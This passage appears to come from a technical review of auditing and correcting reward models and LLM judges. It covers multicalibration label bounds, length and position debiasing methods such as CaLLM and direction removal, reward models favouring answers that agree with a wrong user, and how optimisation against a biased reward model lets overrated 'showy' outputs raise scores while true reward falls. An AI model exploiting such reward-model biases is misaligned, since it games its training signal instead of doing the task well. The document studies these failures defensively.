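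Comparisons require slightly less data to cover a rare feature. If 1% of answers have a feature, independently of each other, about 2% of pairs contain exactly one answer that has it, so collecting 400 such pairs takes about 20,000 comparisons.

The number of labels needed in each group grows with the logarithm of the number of groups tested, so the number of groups matters much less than their size. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, an auditor who tests one group needs a threshold of about 1.6 standard errors, which a bias of 0.1 reaches on average with about 70 labels in the group. Testing all 3.7 million groups raises the threshold to about 5.6 standard errors and the number of labels needed in each group to about 770. Testing the billion groups with six conditions raises the number of labels only to about 1,050.

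But longer definitions also describe rarer groups, and a rich subgroup class requires many labels mainly because most of its groups are small. If each condition halves the group, a group with four conditions contains one output in 16, one with six contains one in 64, and one with ten contains one in 1,024. Getting 400 labels in a ten-condition group would take about 410,000 labels in total.

### Published bounds on the number of labels

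Theorists have recently worked out how many labels it takes to train a predictor that meets each of these conditions. In the table, N is the number of groups and ε is the permitted error, averaged over all outputs. For multicalibration, ε bounds the sum of a group's absolute biases over all score levels. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that C can divide in every possible way. It is at most log₂ N, or 21 for the 3.7 million groups. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it is useful only for comparing rows.

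| Condition | Labels needed | With ε = 0.05 and N = 3.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration without groups | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Multiaccuracy | log N/ε² | 6,000 |
| Multiaccuracy and overall calibration, random scores | log N/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 | 7,800 |
| Multiaccuracy and overall calibration, fixed scores | log N/ε² + (log N)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 13,300 |
| Multicalibration | log N/ε² + 1/ε³ | 14,000 |
| Multicalibration, searching C only through ERM | d/ε³ | 168,000 |

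*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) established the exponent of 3. Without groups, a predictor can give every output the overall pass rate, and estimating that one average takes about 1/ε² labels. The paper constructs a small family of groups for which one average is not enough. The predictor has to get roughly 1/ε separate pass rates right, and each takes about 1/ε² labels. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, the exponent is 2, because N groups divide the outputs into at most 2^N cells and the developer can estimate each cell's pass rate directly.

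This bound is much lower than earlier ones. When converted to the same measure of error, the original algorithm's guarantee requires about 1/ε⁷ labels. At ε = 0.05, that is about 1.3 billion labels, compared with 8,000 under the new bound.

The first algorithms to reach the new bound gave random scores, so the same output could score differently each time. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that fixed scores can do equally well. Simply fixing the random choices can ruin calibration. Suppose two outputs are equally common, and one always fails while the other always passes. A predictor gives the failing output 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and gives the passing output 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. Then a third of the outputs that score 1/3 pass, as do two-thirds of those that score 2/3, so the predictor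 is perfectly calibrated. But if each output has to keep one of those two scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth solve this problem by narrowing the range of possible scores for outputs that appear often in the data, whose pass rates are better known.

Random scores do have an advantage over fixed scores for the weaker combination of multiaccuracy and overall calibration. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) proved both rates in the table and showed that neither can be improved by more than logarithmic factors, at least once the class of groups is moderately large. The paper's method for fixed scores may also take exponential time. A developer who wants repeatable scores may therefore gain little by accepting the weaker condition.

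The last row shows how computing limits increase the number of labels needed. An algorithm that can list every group needs about 14,000 labels in this example. Okoroafor proves that, for classes in a certain range of complexity, an algorithm that can search only through ERM needs about d/ε³ labels. The worst classes in this proof are artificial, so a class of practical interest may need fewer.

Estimating more than an average also takes more labels. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives an upper bound of about 1/ε^(k+2) labels, plus the same term for the number of groups, for predictors that output k linked statistics. With one statistic, the exponent is 3, as before. With two, such as an average rating and its spread, the exponent is 4, and 1/ε⁴ is 160,000 at ε = 0.05.

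The bounds in the table understate the difficulty of rare groups because ε is an average over all outputs. Catching a bias of 0.1 on a 1% group requires ε = 0.001, for which the multiaccuracy formula gives about 15 million labels. Fewer are enough, because outputs outside the group add no noise to the group's average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this fact to bound the bias within each group directly, with about log N/(α²γ) labels, where α is the bias to be caught and γ is the group's share of outputs. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this is about 150,000 labels. The number of labels needed is thus inversely proportional to the group's share rather than to the square of its share.

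### Reusing labels over many rounds

These calculations assume that the developer chose the groups before looking at the labels. In a correction loop, each new question depends on earlier answers, so the usual allowance for the number of groups is not enough.

Suppose a reward model correctly gives every output a score of 0.5, and the developer has 1,000 labels. An auditor randomly splits the outputs into two halves 101 times and notes which half looks more overrated each time. Any difference between the halves is noise. The auditor then builds a new group from the outputs that were in the more overrated half in most of the splits. On the same labels, a function equal to 1 inside this group and −1 outside it has a correlation of about 0.10 with the residual, more than six standard errors from zero. The largest of the 101 original correlations would be about 0.04. The new group shows no bias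 on fresh labels.

A correction loop works in much the same way, since the reward model after 100 rounds combines 100 functions chosen using earlier results. Even a loop that picks from a fixed list of groups has this problem when it corrects bands of scores, because the labels affect which outputs fall in each band.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse one set of labels instead of collecting fresh ones for every correction, and they limit how much information about those labels the loop receives. For each group and band, the loop submits the current average score. If the score is close enough to the average label, the loop receives only confirmation that the score is acceptable. Otherwise, it receives the average label with random noise added to hide the effect of any single label. Nearly all submissions get the first response, which reveals very little, and the number of corrections has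 a fixed limit.

Noisy answers greatly reduce the number of labels needed, at least on paper. Suppose the tolerance, band width and minimum group share are all 0.1, and ignore constants and the factor of log N. With fresh labels for each correction, the bound is ten billion labels. With noisy answers, the bound is the ten million mentioned earlier. If all the questions could be set in advance, about 100,000 labels would be enough.

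Few developers have the resources for any of these. Setting some labels aside for a final audit is more practical, but it works properly only once. If the model fails the audit and the developer makes another correction in response, that correction depends on the audit labels, so a second audit on them is less trustworthy than the first.

### Cheaper searches

Several methods make the search easier by narrowing what the audit looks for or by using outside knowledge. A developer who can name a suspected group doesn't need to search for it.

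Low-degree multicalibration, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, saves work by weighting the residual by simple polynomials of the score instead of checking every score band. Its lowest level is multiaccuracy. The next level adds one average for each group, that of the residual multiplied by the score. For the long answers in the earlier example, whose errors cancelled between high and low scores, this average is (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2)/2 = 0.05, so the audit can detect the bias. Multiplying by the score also gives more weight to errors at the top of the scale, which matter most for optimisation.

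Such an audit still misses more complicated patterns. If equal numbers of answers score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with residuals of +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, the average residual is zero, whether or not it is weighted by the score. Weighting by the squared score as well reveals the error, but the average is only 0.003, which would take tens of thousands of labels to distinguish from noise. Gopalan and colleagues prove the largest savings for predictors with many possible outcomes, so pass-or-fail labels benefit less.

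A kernel class makes it possible to calculate the worst function directly. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the class consists of smooth functions built from these similarities, with a limit on their size. Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, in *Kernel Multiaccuracy*, presented in 2025, show that the function in this class with the largest correlation with the residual is proportional to

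average over labelled outputs xᵢ of k(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

It is high for an output if similar outputs were overrated. The method fits a kernel regression to the model's errors and subtracts the result from the scores only once. On standard tabular datasets, its reported multiaccuracy is as good as or better than that of competing methods.

The class can contain very complicated functions, but the limit on size strongly favours smooth ones. Suppose the 50 attributes are again independent and balanced, and that the similarity between two outputs falls by 10% for each attribute on which they differ. A parity of four attributes then produces a signal only 1.2% as strong as an equally large bias that depends on one attribute. The method avoids a hard search by giving almost no weight to patterns like this parity, which make the search hard. Like ridge regression on an embedding, it also returns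 a function rather than a named subgroup.

Proxy groups help when the developer knows which group to check but can't tell which outputs belong to it. Deciding whether an answer is flattering may need a human reader, for instance, and the developer may have only a classifier that guesses. Bharti and colleagues showed in 2025 that auditing such a proxy gives an upper limit on the violation in the true group. A simple version follows from the fact that a residual is never larger than 1:

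|E[true group × residual]| ≤ |E[proxy group × residual]| + share of outputs where the two groups differ

If the audit of the proxy gives 0.005 and the classifier is wrong on 2% of outputs, the true value is at most 0.025. This still allows an average overrating of 0.5 for a group that makes up 5% of outputs. Proxies therefore give useful limits for common groups but need to be extremely accurate to do so for rare ones.

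In a bias bounty, outsiders search for the groups. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth formalised this in 2022. A participant submits a group together with a model that does better on it than the current one. The organiser tests the claim on held-out labels and, if it holds, uses the new model for that group. When groups overlap, this can undo an earlier improvement, just as correcting code disturbed the scores of long answers in the earlier example. The scheme can therefore return to an earlier version of the model for any group on which performance has got worse.

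Each accepted submission lowers the overall error by the group's share times the improvement within it. If the error starts at 0.2 and the organiser requires each submission to reduce it by at least 0.002, at most 100 submissions can be accepted. People may notice groups that no automatic search would try, and they can name what they find. But the organiser still needs enough labels in each submitted group, and has to protect the held-out labels from participants who learn from earlier results. The organiser also checks only the groups that somebody chose to submit.

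### Distance to the nearest multicalibrated model

Another way to judge a reward model is by how much its scores would have to change to make it perfectly multicalibrated. In the 2026 conference paper *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues show that in general no finite number of labels is enough to measure this distance.

Overlap between groups makes auditing difficult. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of answer, with pass rates of 20%, 80% and 20%. One group contains the first and second kinds, the other contains the second and third, and the reward model gives every answer 0.5. Half of the answers in each group pass, so the model is perfectly multicalibrated on the two groups, and its distance from the nearest perfectly multicalibrated predictor is zero. If the first pass rate changes to 20.001%, no single score matches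 the pass rates of both groups. The only perfectly multicalibrated predictor is then the one that gives each kind its true pass rate, so the distance jumps to 0.3. An auditor would have to know the first pass rate exactly to tell the two cases apart.

A natural alternative is to measure how far the model is from being calibrated on each group separately, weight that by the group's size, and report the largest value. In the example, this value is almost zero in both cases, and labels can confirm that. But it can be a poor guide for improving the scores in small steps. Derhake and colleagues give an example in which small changes don't reduce it, although a large change would.

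They propose two equivalent measures that avoid both problems. One smooths out the jumps in the distance. The other requires calibration on both the groups and their intersections. In the example, the second kind of answer is the intersection, so the model is far from acceptable whether the first pass rate is 20% or 20.001%. Checking intersections can take a lot of data and computation, because k groups can have up to 2^k of them, many of them rare. The ordinary violations used earlier, such as the average residual weighted by group membership, don't have these jumps, and a developer can estimate them from a finite sample.

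A passed audit therefore shows only that this auditor found no biased group with these labels. With 2,000 random labels, a group that makes up 1% of the outputs has about 20. The standard error for that group is about 0.11, so even an overrating of 0.4 would usually fall short of four standard errors. A shallow tree could also miss a large bias on half of all outputs if no single split reveals it.

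## Results on reward models and language-model judges

Researchers have recently begun to correct reward models and LLM judges directly, so far mostly for biases people already suspected, such as a preference for long answers, the answer shown first, or answers from the judge's own model family. Such a preference is sometimes justified, since a longer answer may cover more. The published methods differ mainly in how they determine how much of the preference to remove.

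### Correcting for length without labels

The simplest method uses no labels. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score is the sum of two parts:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x))

Here c(x) is a measurable characteristic of the output, such as its length in characters. The bonus b depends only on that characteristic, and r* is the score without the bonus. The method estimates the bonus by averaging the scores of outputs of similar length. If answers of about 500 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of about 2,000 characters score 2.5, the method subtracts 1.5 from the longer answer's score advantage when comparing two such answers.

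This requires enough outputs near every length and a bonus that changes smoothly with length. A plain average also depends on how wide a range of lengths counts as similar. The main version therefore uses LOWESS, a standard smoothing method that fits a straight line around each length, giving nearby outputs more weight, and refits with less weight on outliers. It corrects 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

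The method also assumes, in place of using labels, that long answers are on average no better than short ones. This may be false. Suppose the correct average score is 0.4 for short answers and 0.6 for long ones, because many of the questions need several steps. The reward model scores short answers correctly but gives long ones 0.7 on average, so it overrates them by 0.1. The local averages differ by 0.3, and the method removes all of it. The corrected reward model then underrates long answers by 0.2 relative to short ones. A residual audit with labels would have removed only the 0.1 error.

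Huang and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is labeled as better. Their best variant, which subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character and then applies the smoothing, raised the benchmark score by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Four of the models got worse, by about one point at most. Smoothing alone reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, compared with 0.21 for the fixed penalty alone. Only the benchmark score shows whether the correction was right, because the method would bring the correlation close to zero even if long answers really were better.

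Smoothing adapts to the reward model, reversing more preferences in models that reacted more strongly to length. A fixed penalty has to suit both the scale of the scores and the spread of lengths. It did well on RewardBench but was less reliable on AlpacaEval, where answers differ more in length. Smoothing also worked for Markdown formatting, raising the average RewardBench score by 1.86 points.

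Huang and colleagues then trained policies on the corrected scores. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst of five answers, and the policy learned to prefer the best. In one run with Llama 3 8B, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the fixed penalty and 50.5% with smoothing. In one run with Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 62.8%, 67.5% and 69.5%. The cruder fixed penalty therefore produced most of the improvement. GPT-4 judged the answers, with a statistical adjustment that discounts length, so the evaluation and the correction both assume that length deserves no credit.

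### Treating a judge's biases as subgroups

With human labels, an auditor can measure how much of a preference is a mistake. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* does this for LLM judges that compare two answers, and divides the answer pairs into subgroups for each suspected bias. The subgroups for length are pairs where the first answer is longer than the second, shorter, or the same length. The subgroups for model family are pairs where the judge's own family wrote only the first answer, only the second, both, or neither.

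Position is harder to define, because every comparison has an answer that comes first. The paper therefore orders the two answers alphabetically by the names of the models that wrote them, then checks which one came first in the judge's input. For example, one subgroup contains the comparisons between Alpaca and Vicuna in which Alpaca's answer came first.

A subgroup's bias is its largest average residual in any band of the judge's confidence. CaLLM, the paper's correction method, doesn't require subgroup labels. It runs MCGrad, the boosted-tree method described earlier, on the judge's confidence and 4 to 32 numbers that summarise the difference between the two answers' embeddings. A variant adds the subgroups as extra features.

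### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem gives the full form of the bound mentioned earlier, which limits the bias left in a subgroup defined by the full text. Suppose the corrected judge is already multicalibrated for functions of the representation, with tolerance α. Then the bias in a subgroup, within one band of confidence, is at most

[α · τ + P(band) · (λ · φ + ψ · χ)] / P(subgroup and band)

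- τ measures sampling noise and is at most 1/2.
- λ is the part of the judge's error that the representation misses, and φ is the part of the subgroup's membership that it misses.
- ψ is the gap between what the representation reveals about membership and the function that the auditor uses in its place.
- χ limits how much error remains visible in the representation after the correction.

A better auditor can reduce α, ψ and χ, but λ · φ, the product of the two gaps described earlier, depends on the representation. The paper proves that this term is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a subgroup makes up 20% of comparisons, and people choose the first answer 75% of the time inside it and 43.75% of the time outside. A judge that always predicts 50% is then perfectly calibrated overall. If the representation is identical for every comparison, no audit that relies on it can find the subgroup's bias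 of 0.25, which exactly equals the bound in this case.

Naming the subgroup as a feature makes φ and ψ zero, which leaves α · τ / P(subgroup and band). The guarantee is still weak for rare subgroups. With α = 0.02, confidences near 50%, and a band that holds half of the subgroup, the bias can reach about 0.06 if the subgroup makes up 10% of comparisons, and 0.2 if it makes up 1%. The theorem also assumes multicalibration, so it doesn't show that MCGrad achieves it with a limited number of labels.

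A second theorem concerns accuracy. The judge's verdict changes whenever the correction moves its confidence f across 50%. If the corrected judge is multicalibrated both where the original judge chose the first answer and where it chose the second, the gain in accuracy is at least

E[|2f(x) − 1| · (1 if the verdict changed, 0 if not)] − 2α · (τ₁ + τ₂)

where f is the corrected confidence and τ₁ and τ₂ are the noise terms for the two groups. Suppose the correction changes 10% of verdicts and is 60% confident in each new one, so that the first term is 0.02. If the original judge chose each answer half the time, the second term is at most about 1.4α. Accuracy must then rise if α is below 0.014.

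### CaLLM on five datasets

The main experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. Its answers included a stated confidence. The table shows how much CaLLM reduced the judge's calibration error on each kind of subgroup without being given the subgroups. The reductions are calculated from the paper's percentage measure of calibration error, which accounts for each subgroup's share of the data. The paper also reports the errors in units of sampling noise.

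| Dataset | Comparisons | Position | Length | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 77% | 75% | – |
| ArenaExpl (chat) | 53,800 | 77% | 72% | 84% |
| PPE (chat in many languages) | 10,200 | 64% | 53% | 68% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6% | 60% | 23% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 15% | 17% | 1% |

CaLLM's median reductions in error are about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family, but it did far better on the larger datasets. Its small improvement in position error on RewardBench depends on the measure, since the error rose from 3.35 to 3.70 in units of sampling noise. The four rival methods had median reductions of at most 36% for position, 22% for length and 31% for family. BPC runs the judge on both orders and averages the verdicts. PORTIA interleaves pieces of the two answers in one prompt. CalibraEval uses swapped orders to learn a map that removes the preference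 for one position, and LenControl predicts what the judge's verdict would be if both answers were equally long.

CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 cases. The three exceptions were on the two smallest datasets, RewardBench and MT-Bench. On RewardBench, BPC left a lower position error than CaLLM (6.1% against 6.9%), and LenControl left a lower family error than CaLLM (4.7% against 5.2%). On MT-Bench, BPC left a lower family error than CaLLM (10.5% against 11.9%). Adding the named subgroups cut CaLLM's position error on RewardBench to 4.7%, the lowest of any method.

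Much of the improvement has little to do with particular biases. On the three largest datasets, the raw judge's log loss was between 0.73 and 0.76, worse than the 0.69 from always assigning 50%. On ArenaExpl, the raw judge's error was the same 16.1% for position, for family, and for 1,000 subgroups generated from the embeddings, so it probably reflects mainly general miscalibration. Platt scaling, which uses the same labels to fit one curve for all confidences, is therefore a fairer baseline than the raw judge. The figures below are errors in percent.

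| | ArenaExpl position | ArenaExpl length | ArenaExpl family | PKU length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 22.5 |
| Platt scaling | 5.2 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| CaLLM | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| CaLLM with named subgroups | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Platt scaling removes most of the position and family error on ArenaExpl but much less of the length error. CaLLM helps most clearly with length, where a single curve can't separate justified preferences for long answers from unjustified ones. Naming the subgroups also helps most with length. It lowered every error for the main judge, though a few errors rose slightly with a different judge or embedding.

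The CaLLM paper finds no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of the 14 cases after correction. That standard is lenient because it allows any error below 4.71 times the sampling noise. A perfectly calibrated judge's error would average about 1.6 times the noise and would exceed 4.71 times the noise only about once in 100,000 tries. The position error on ArenaExpl passed at 4.3 times the noise, but some real bias very probably remained.

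The trees predicted subgroup membership from the representation with a median accuracy of 98% for family, 92% for length and 76% for position. On PKU their accuracy for position was no better than chance, yet CaLLM still cut the position error by 77%. This fits the theorem, which allows a correction to protect a subgroup that it can't identify. But Platt scaling, which has no information about position, removed more than half of the same error. It also isn't clear what the position subgroups contain on PKU, because both answers in a pair come from the same model and alphabetical order can't separate them.

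CaLLM raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average, for example from 63% to 69% on PKU and from 79% to 81% on MT-Bench. Platt scaling raised it by only about 1.4 points. Most of CaLLM's extra gain probably comes from the human choices, from which the trees learn what people prefer as well as where the judge is biased. Training the same trees on the embeddings alone would show how much the original judge still contributes.

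The correction also worked for a weaker judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, with the lowest error in 10 of 12 cases. In another test, embeddings from a small separate model replaced the judge's own. CaLLM still beat the best competing method in 10 of 14 cases, although the length error rose on all five datasets. A developer can therefore correct a judge without access to its internal activations.

CaLLM inherits any bias in the human labels. The method doesn't establish that length causes the judge's error, because another feature correlated with length could produce the same residuals. Since the trees work on the difference between two answers, the corrected preferences need not correspond to any score for a single answer. The paper leaves single-answer scoring to future work, and none of its experiments involves training a policy against the corrected judge.

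### Removing a direction inside a reward model

A developer with access to a reward model's activations can try to remove a bias from them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three belong to the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one is a recent Llama-based model from AllenAI, and one is an older DeBERTa-based model.

They begin with pairs of examples that differ in the suspected bias but otherwise match. For length, each pair has a short and a long correct answer to the same school maths problem. They average the last-layer activations of the long answers, subtract the average for the short ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p. For every new output with activation h, they then remove the part that lies along p:

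h becomes h − (p · h) p

Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of these activations, w · h plus a constant. In that case the change to the score is simple:

r becomes r − (w · p)(p · h)

Fein and colleagues choose the pattern in advance and remove the reward model's entire response to it. Both answers in each pair are correct, so the direction should mostly reflect length rather than quality. A correction from ridge regression on the activations has the same form, but its weights come from the residuals.

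To measure length bias, they compared a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of either similar length or nearly 480 words. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model preferred the correct answer.

| | Short, before | Long, before | Short, after | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
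| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The old model favours long answers, but the four recent ones penalise them. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far. A fixed length penalty would make these four models worse on this test. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in every model, though not significantly for Skywork Llama 8B. Without its length bias, DeBERTa had little ability left to identify correct answers, choosing them slightly less than half the time.

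The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. They scored a correct answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when "I'm not entirely sure" was added to the correct answer. The correction reduced this penalty to below two points in the four recent models and slightly reversed it in DeBERTa. Even after the correction, when a model ranked the plain answers correctly, it usually scored the direct version of the correct answer above the version expressing doubt, so the correction didn't simply make the models reward doubt.

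Removing a direction completely can overcorrect. In another test, the models chose "low", "medium" or "high" to state confidence in an answer. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correlation between the chosen level and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when Fein and colleagues removed the whole direction, but fell to 0.01 when they subtracted one and a half times as much. For the AllenAI model, it rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with half the correction and fell to 0.10 with the full correction. A developer therefore needs some labelled examples to choose the strength.

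The reward models also showed position bias: their accuracy varied with the place of the correct option in a list inside the prompt. This differs from the bias in LLM judges, which can favour the first or second answer they are shown, because these reward models score one answer at a time. On maths questions with four options, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions was 27.7 points before the correction and 4.3 after. The recent models varied less, and the correction helped some of them only a little.

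Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. Fein and colleagues show that none of their corrections reduced average accuracy by as much as five points, a wide margin about equal to the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The largest drops in individual models were about two points.

### Length bias among answers to one prompt

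Fein and colleagues also compared their method directly with the smoothing method of Huang and colleagues. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. On AlpacaEval prompts, smoothing worked well by its own standard, cutting the average strength of the correlation between score and length over all prompts together from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the table gives the average strength of the correlation within prompts, as well as the accuracy of the selected answers on the maths problems.

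| | AlpacaEval, correlation | Maths, correlation | Maths, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.10 | 0.08 | 62.1% |
| Smoothing | 0.12 | 0.10 | 61.2% |
| Direction removed | 0.04 | 0.01 | 62.8% |

Pooling the prompts can create a bias where none existed. Suppose an easy prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 0.8, and a hard one has answers of 400 and 500 words that both score 0.5. Length has no effect on the score within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four answers falls by 0.09 for every 100 words. Subtracting that line gives the longer answer to each prompt an advantage of 0.09. Something similar may have happened on the maths problems, where smoothing raised the within-prompt correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B from about zero to 0.13. A residual audit can avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same prompt.

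The gain in accuracy from removing the direction came entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. On AlpacaEval, for four models, the selected answers beat the uncorrected reward model's picks in slightly more than half of comparisons. For the AllenAI model, they won only 46.2%, fewer than with smoothing. Fein and colleagues built a new direction for this test from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt without checking their quality, so it may also have captured real differences in quality.

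### Biases that no single direction captures

The same correction worked less well for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this in many cases, but it also made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions. On one set of reasoning tasks, the correction lowered the rate at which Skywork Qwen 8B switched to a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also lowered the share of the model's mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

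The error occurs only where two conditions intersect: the answer agrees with the user, and the user is wrong. Correcting for agreement in general would therefore make the reward less accurate when the user is right. A tree could split on both conditions if the representation showed whether the user was right. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations to separate the two kinds of agreement, but it did poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For separating short answers from long ones, the area was 0.84 for DeBERTa and almost 1 for the other models. A residual audit on the same activations might therefore miss much of this bias, although a non-linear auditor could find more than a linear one.

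The last bias concerns writing style. For 4,800 chat answers, they measured how likely each of ten language models was to write the text, compared with the other models, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.37 between Skywork Qwen 0.6B's rewards and text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B. All five reward models favoured Qwen 2.5 7B's style. This is weaker evidence of bias than CaLLM's family results, because the analysis doesn't compare the rewards with human judgements of the same answers, and text that resembles Qwen's may be better on average.

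### What the developer has to know in advance

| | Labels | Suspected bias | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | None | A measurable quantity, such as length | Scores | A score for each answer |
| Removing a direction | Matched examples, often with known correct answers | Something that pairs of examples can isolate | Internal activations | A score for each answer |
| CaLLM | Human choices between answers | Optional | The judge's confidence and an embedding | A preference between two answers |

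Smoothing and direction removal both need little data. A few hundred scored outputs are enough for smoothing, and Fein and colleagues built most of their directions from about 500 questions per dataset. Neither method can find a bias that nobody has thought of.

CaLLM lowered a language-model judge's error on 1,000 automatically generated subgroups by a median of 52%, though general recalibration probably accounts for part of this. The subgroups are regions of an embedding with no description attached, so the developer can't learn from the reduction which kinds of answer the judge had overrated.

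## Whether the correction holds once a policy is optimised

Most of the audits described so far check a reward model on outputs from an existing model. Training then changes how often each kind of output appears, favouring those with high scores. The reward model can therefore be heavily biased on the trained policy's outputs even if the correction left almost no bias on the audited ones.

### From the audit distribution to the optimised policy

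Let P be the audit distribution, here the reference model's outputs, and let Q be the distribution of the optimised policy's outputs on the same mix of prompts. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how many times likelier an output is under Q than under P. Averaging the residual under Q means weighting each output by Q(x), which equals P(x) · w(x), so

E_Q[f(x) − y] = E_P[w(x) · (f(x) − y)]

Statisticians call this step a change of measure. It turns the bias after optimisation into a weighted average residual on the audit distribution, which is what multiaccuracy limits. The weighting functions in the subgroup class C can't exceed 1, so the ratio has to be rescaled. If W is its largest value, w(x)/W lies between 0 and 1. If that function belongs to C, then

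E_Q[f(x) − y] ≤ α · W

Suppose training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 60% and changes nothing else. The ratio is then 3 for long answers and 0.5 for the rest. With α = 0.01, the reward model overrates the new policy's outputs by at most 0.03 on average. It is enough for C to contain "all outputs" and "long answers", even if it doesn't contain the ratio itself. The ratio is 0.5 for every output plus another 2.5 for long ones, so the bound is 0.5α + 2.5α, which is again 3α.

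The same reasoning gives a limit on how far mean true reward can fall. If the reward model also underrates the reference model's outputs by no more than α on average, the change in mean true reward is at least the change in mean score minus α(W + 1). So if the mean score rises by more than α(W + 1), mean true reward has risen too.

The earlier example with the sound, poor and showy answers shows how quickly W can grow. At the strongest setting, the showy answer rose from 5% to 84.5% of outputs, a ratio of 16.9. The average residual under the reference model was 0.025, all of it from the showy answer. Multiplying this residual by the ratio gives 0.42, which equals the gap between the final mean score of 1.17 and the final mean true reward of 0.75.

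Best-of-n sampling is relatively safe by this measure because it can't make any output more than n times as likely. Under an exponential tilt with scores between 0 and 1, W can approach e^β, which is about 148 at β = 5 and 22,000 at β = 10. With α = 0.01, the bound is uninformative once W exceeds 100.

The identity needs two conditions. The audit distribution must give some probability to every output the policy produces, and the probability of each label given the input must stay the same. The second condition can fail when the labeller has information that the reward model lacks. Suppose a reward model is given a clinical note but not the conversation that the note summarises. A line of normal vital signs might be accurate 95% of the time when the reference model writes it, but mostly invented once optimisation has favoured the line for its high score. The same text is then less likely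 to pass review. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to such cases, but the class must then contain density ratios that depend on the label as well as the input.

### Universal adaptability

The general idea comes from *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022), which addresses a problem in surveys and public health: estimating the average outcome in a target population using labels from a different source population. The usual method, propensity score reweighting, estimates the density ratio from unlabelled samples of both populations and reweights the source labels, and an analyst has to repeat this for every new target. *Universal adaptability* instead trains one predictor on the source data and averages its predictions over each new target.

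Their theorem compares this predictor with reweighting. If the predictor is multiaccurate for a class of density ratios, its error on any target is at most the error of reweighting with the best-fitting ratio in the class, plus α, plus the average gap between the true ratio and its approximation in the class. They call the condition multicalibration but explain in a footnote that they mean the weaker version, multiaccuracy. *HappyMap* (2023) also notes that multiaccuracy is enough. The bound has no factor of W because they apply α to the ratios without rescaling them.

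For a reward model, the last term means that an approximate ratio will do. If C contains a rescaled function whose average distance from the true ratio is 0.05, the bound grows from αW to αW + 0.05, since a residual on the 0-to-1 scale is never larger than 1. (W is then the largest value of the approximation.)

Kim and colleagues tested the method by using one American health survey to predict 15-year mortality in another with a different mix of people. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, so using the first survey's average as the prediction gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary random forest reduced it to 1.1, and a random forest corrected with a ridge-regression auditor reduced it to 0.5. The correction helped most among people aged 18 to 24, where it cut the error from 6.0 points to 1.8. Among people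 over 75, it raised the error from 0.5 points to 2.2.

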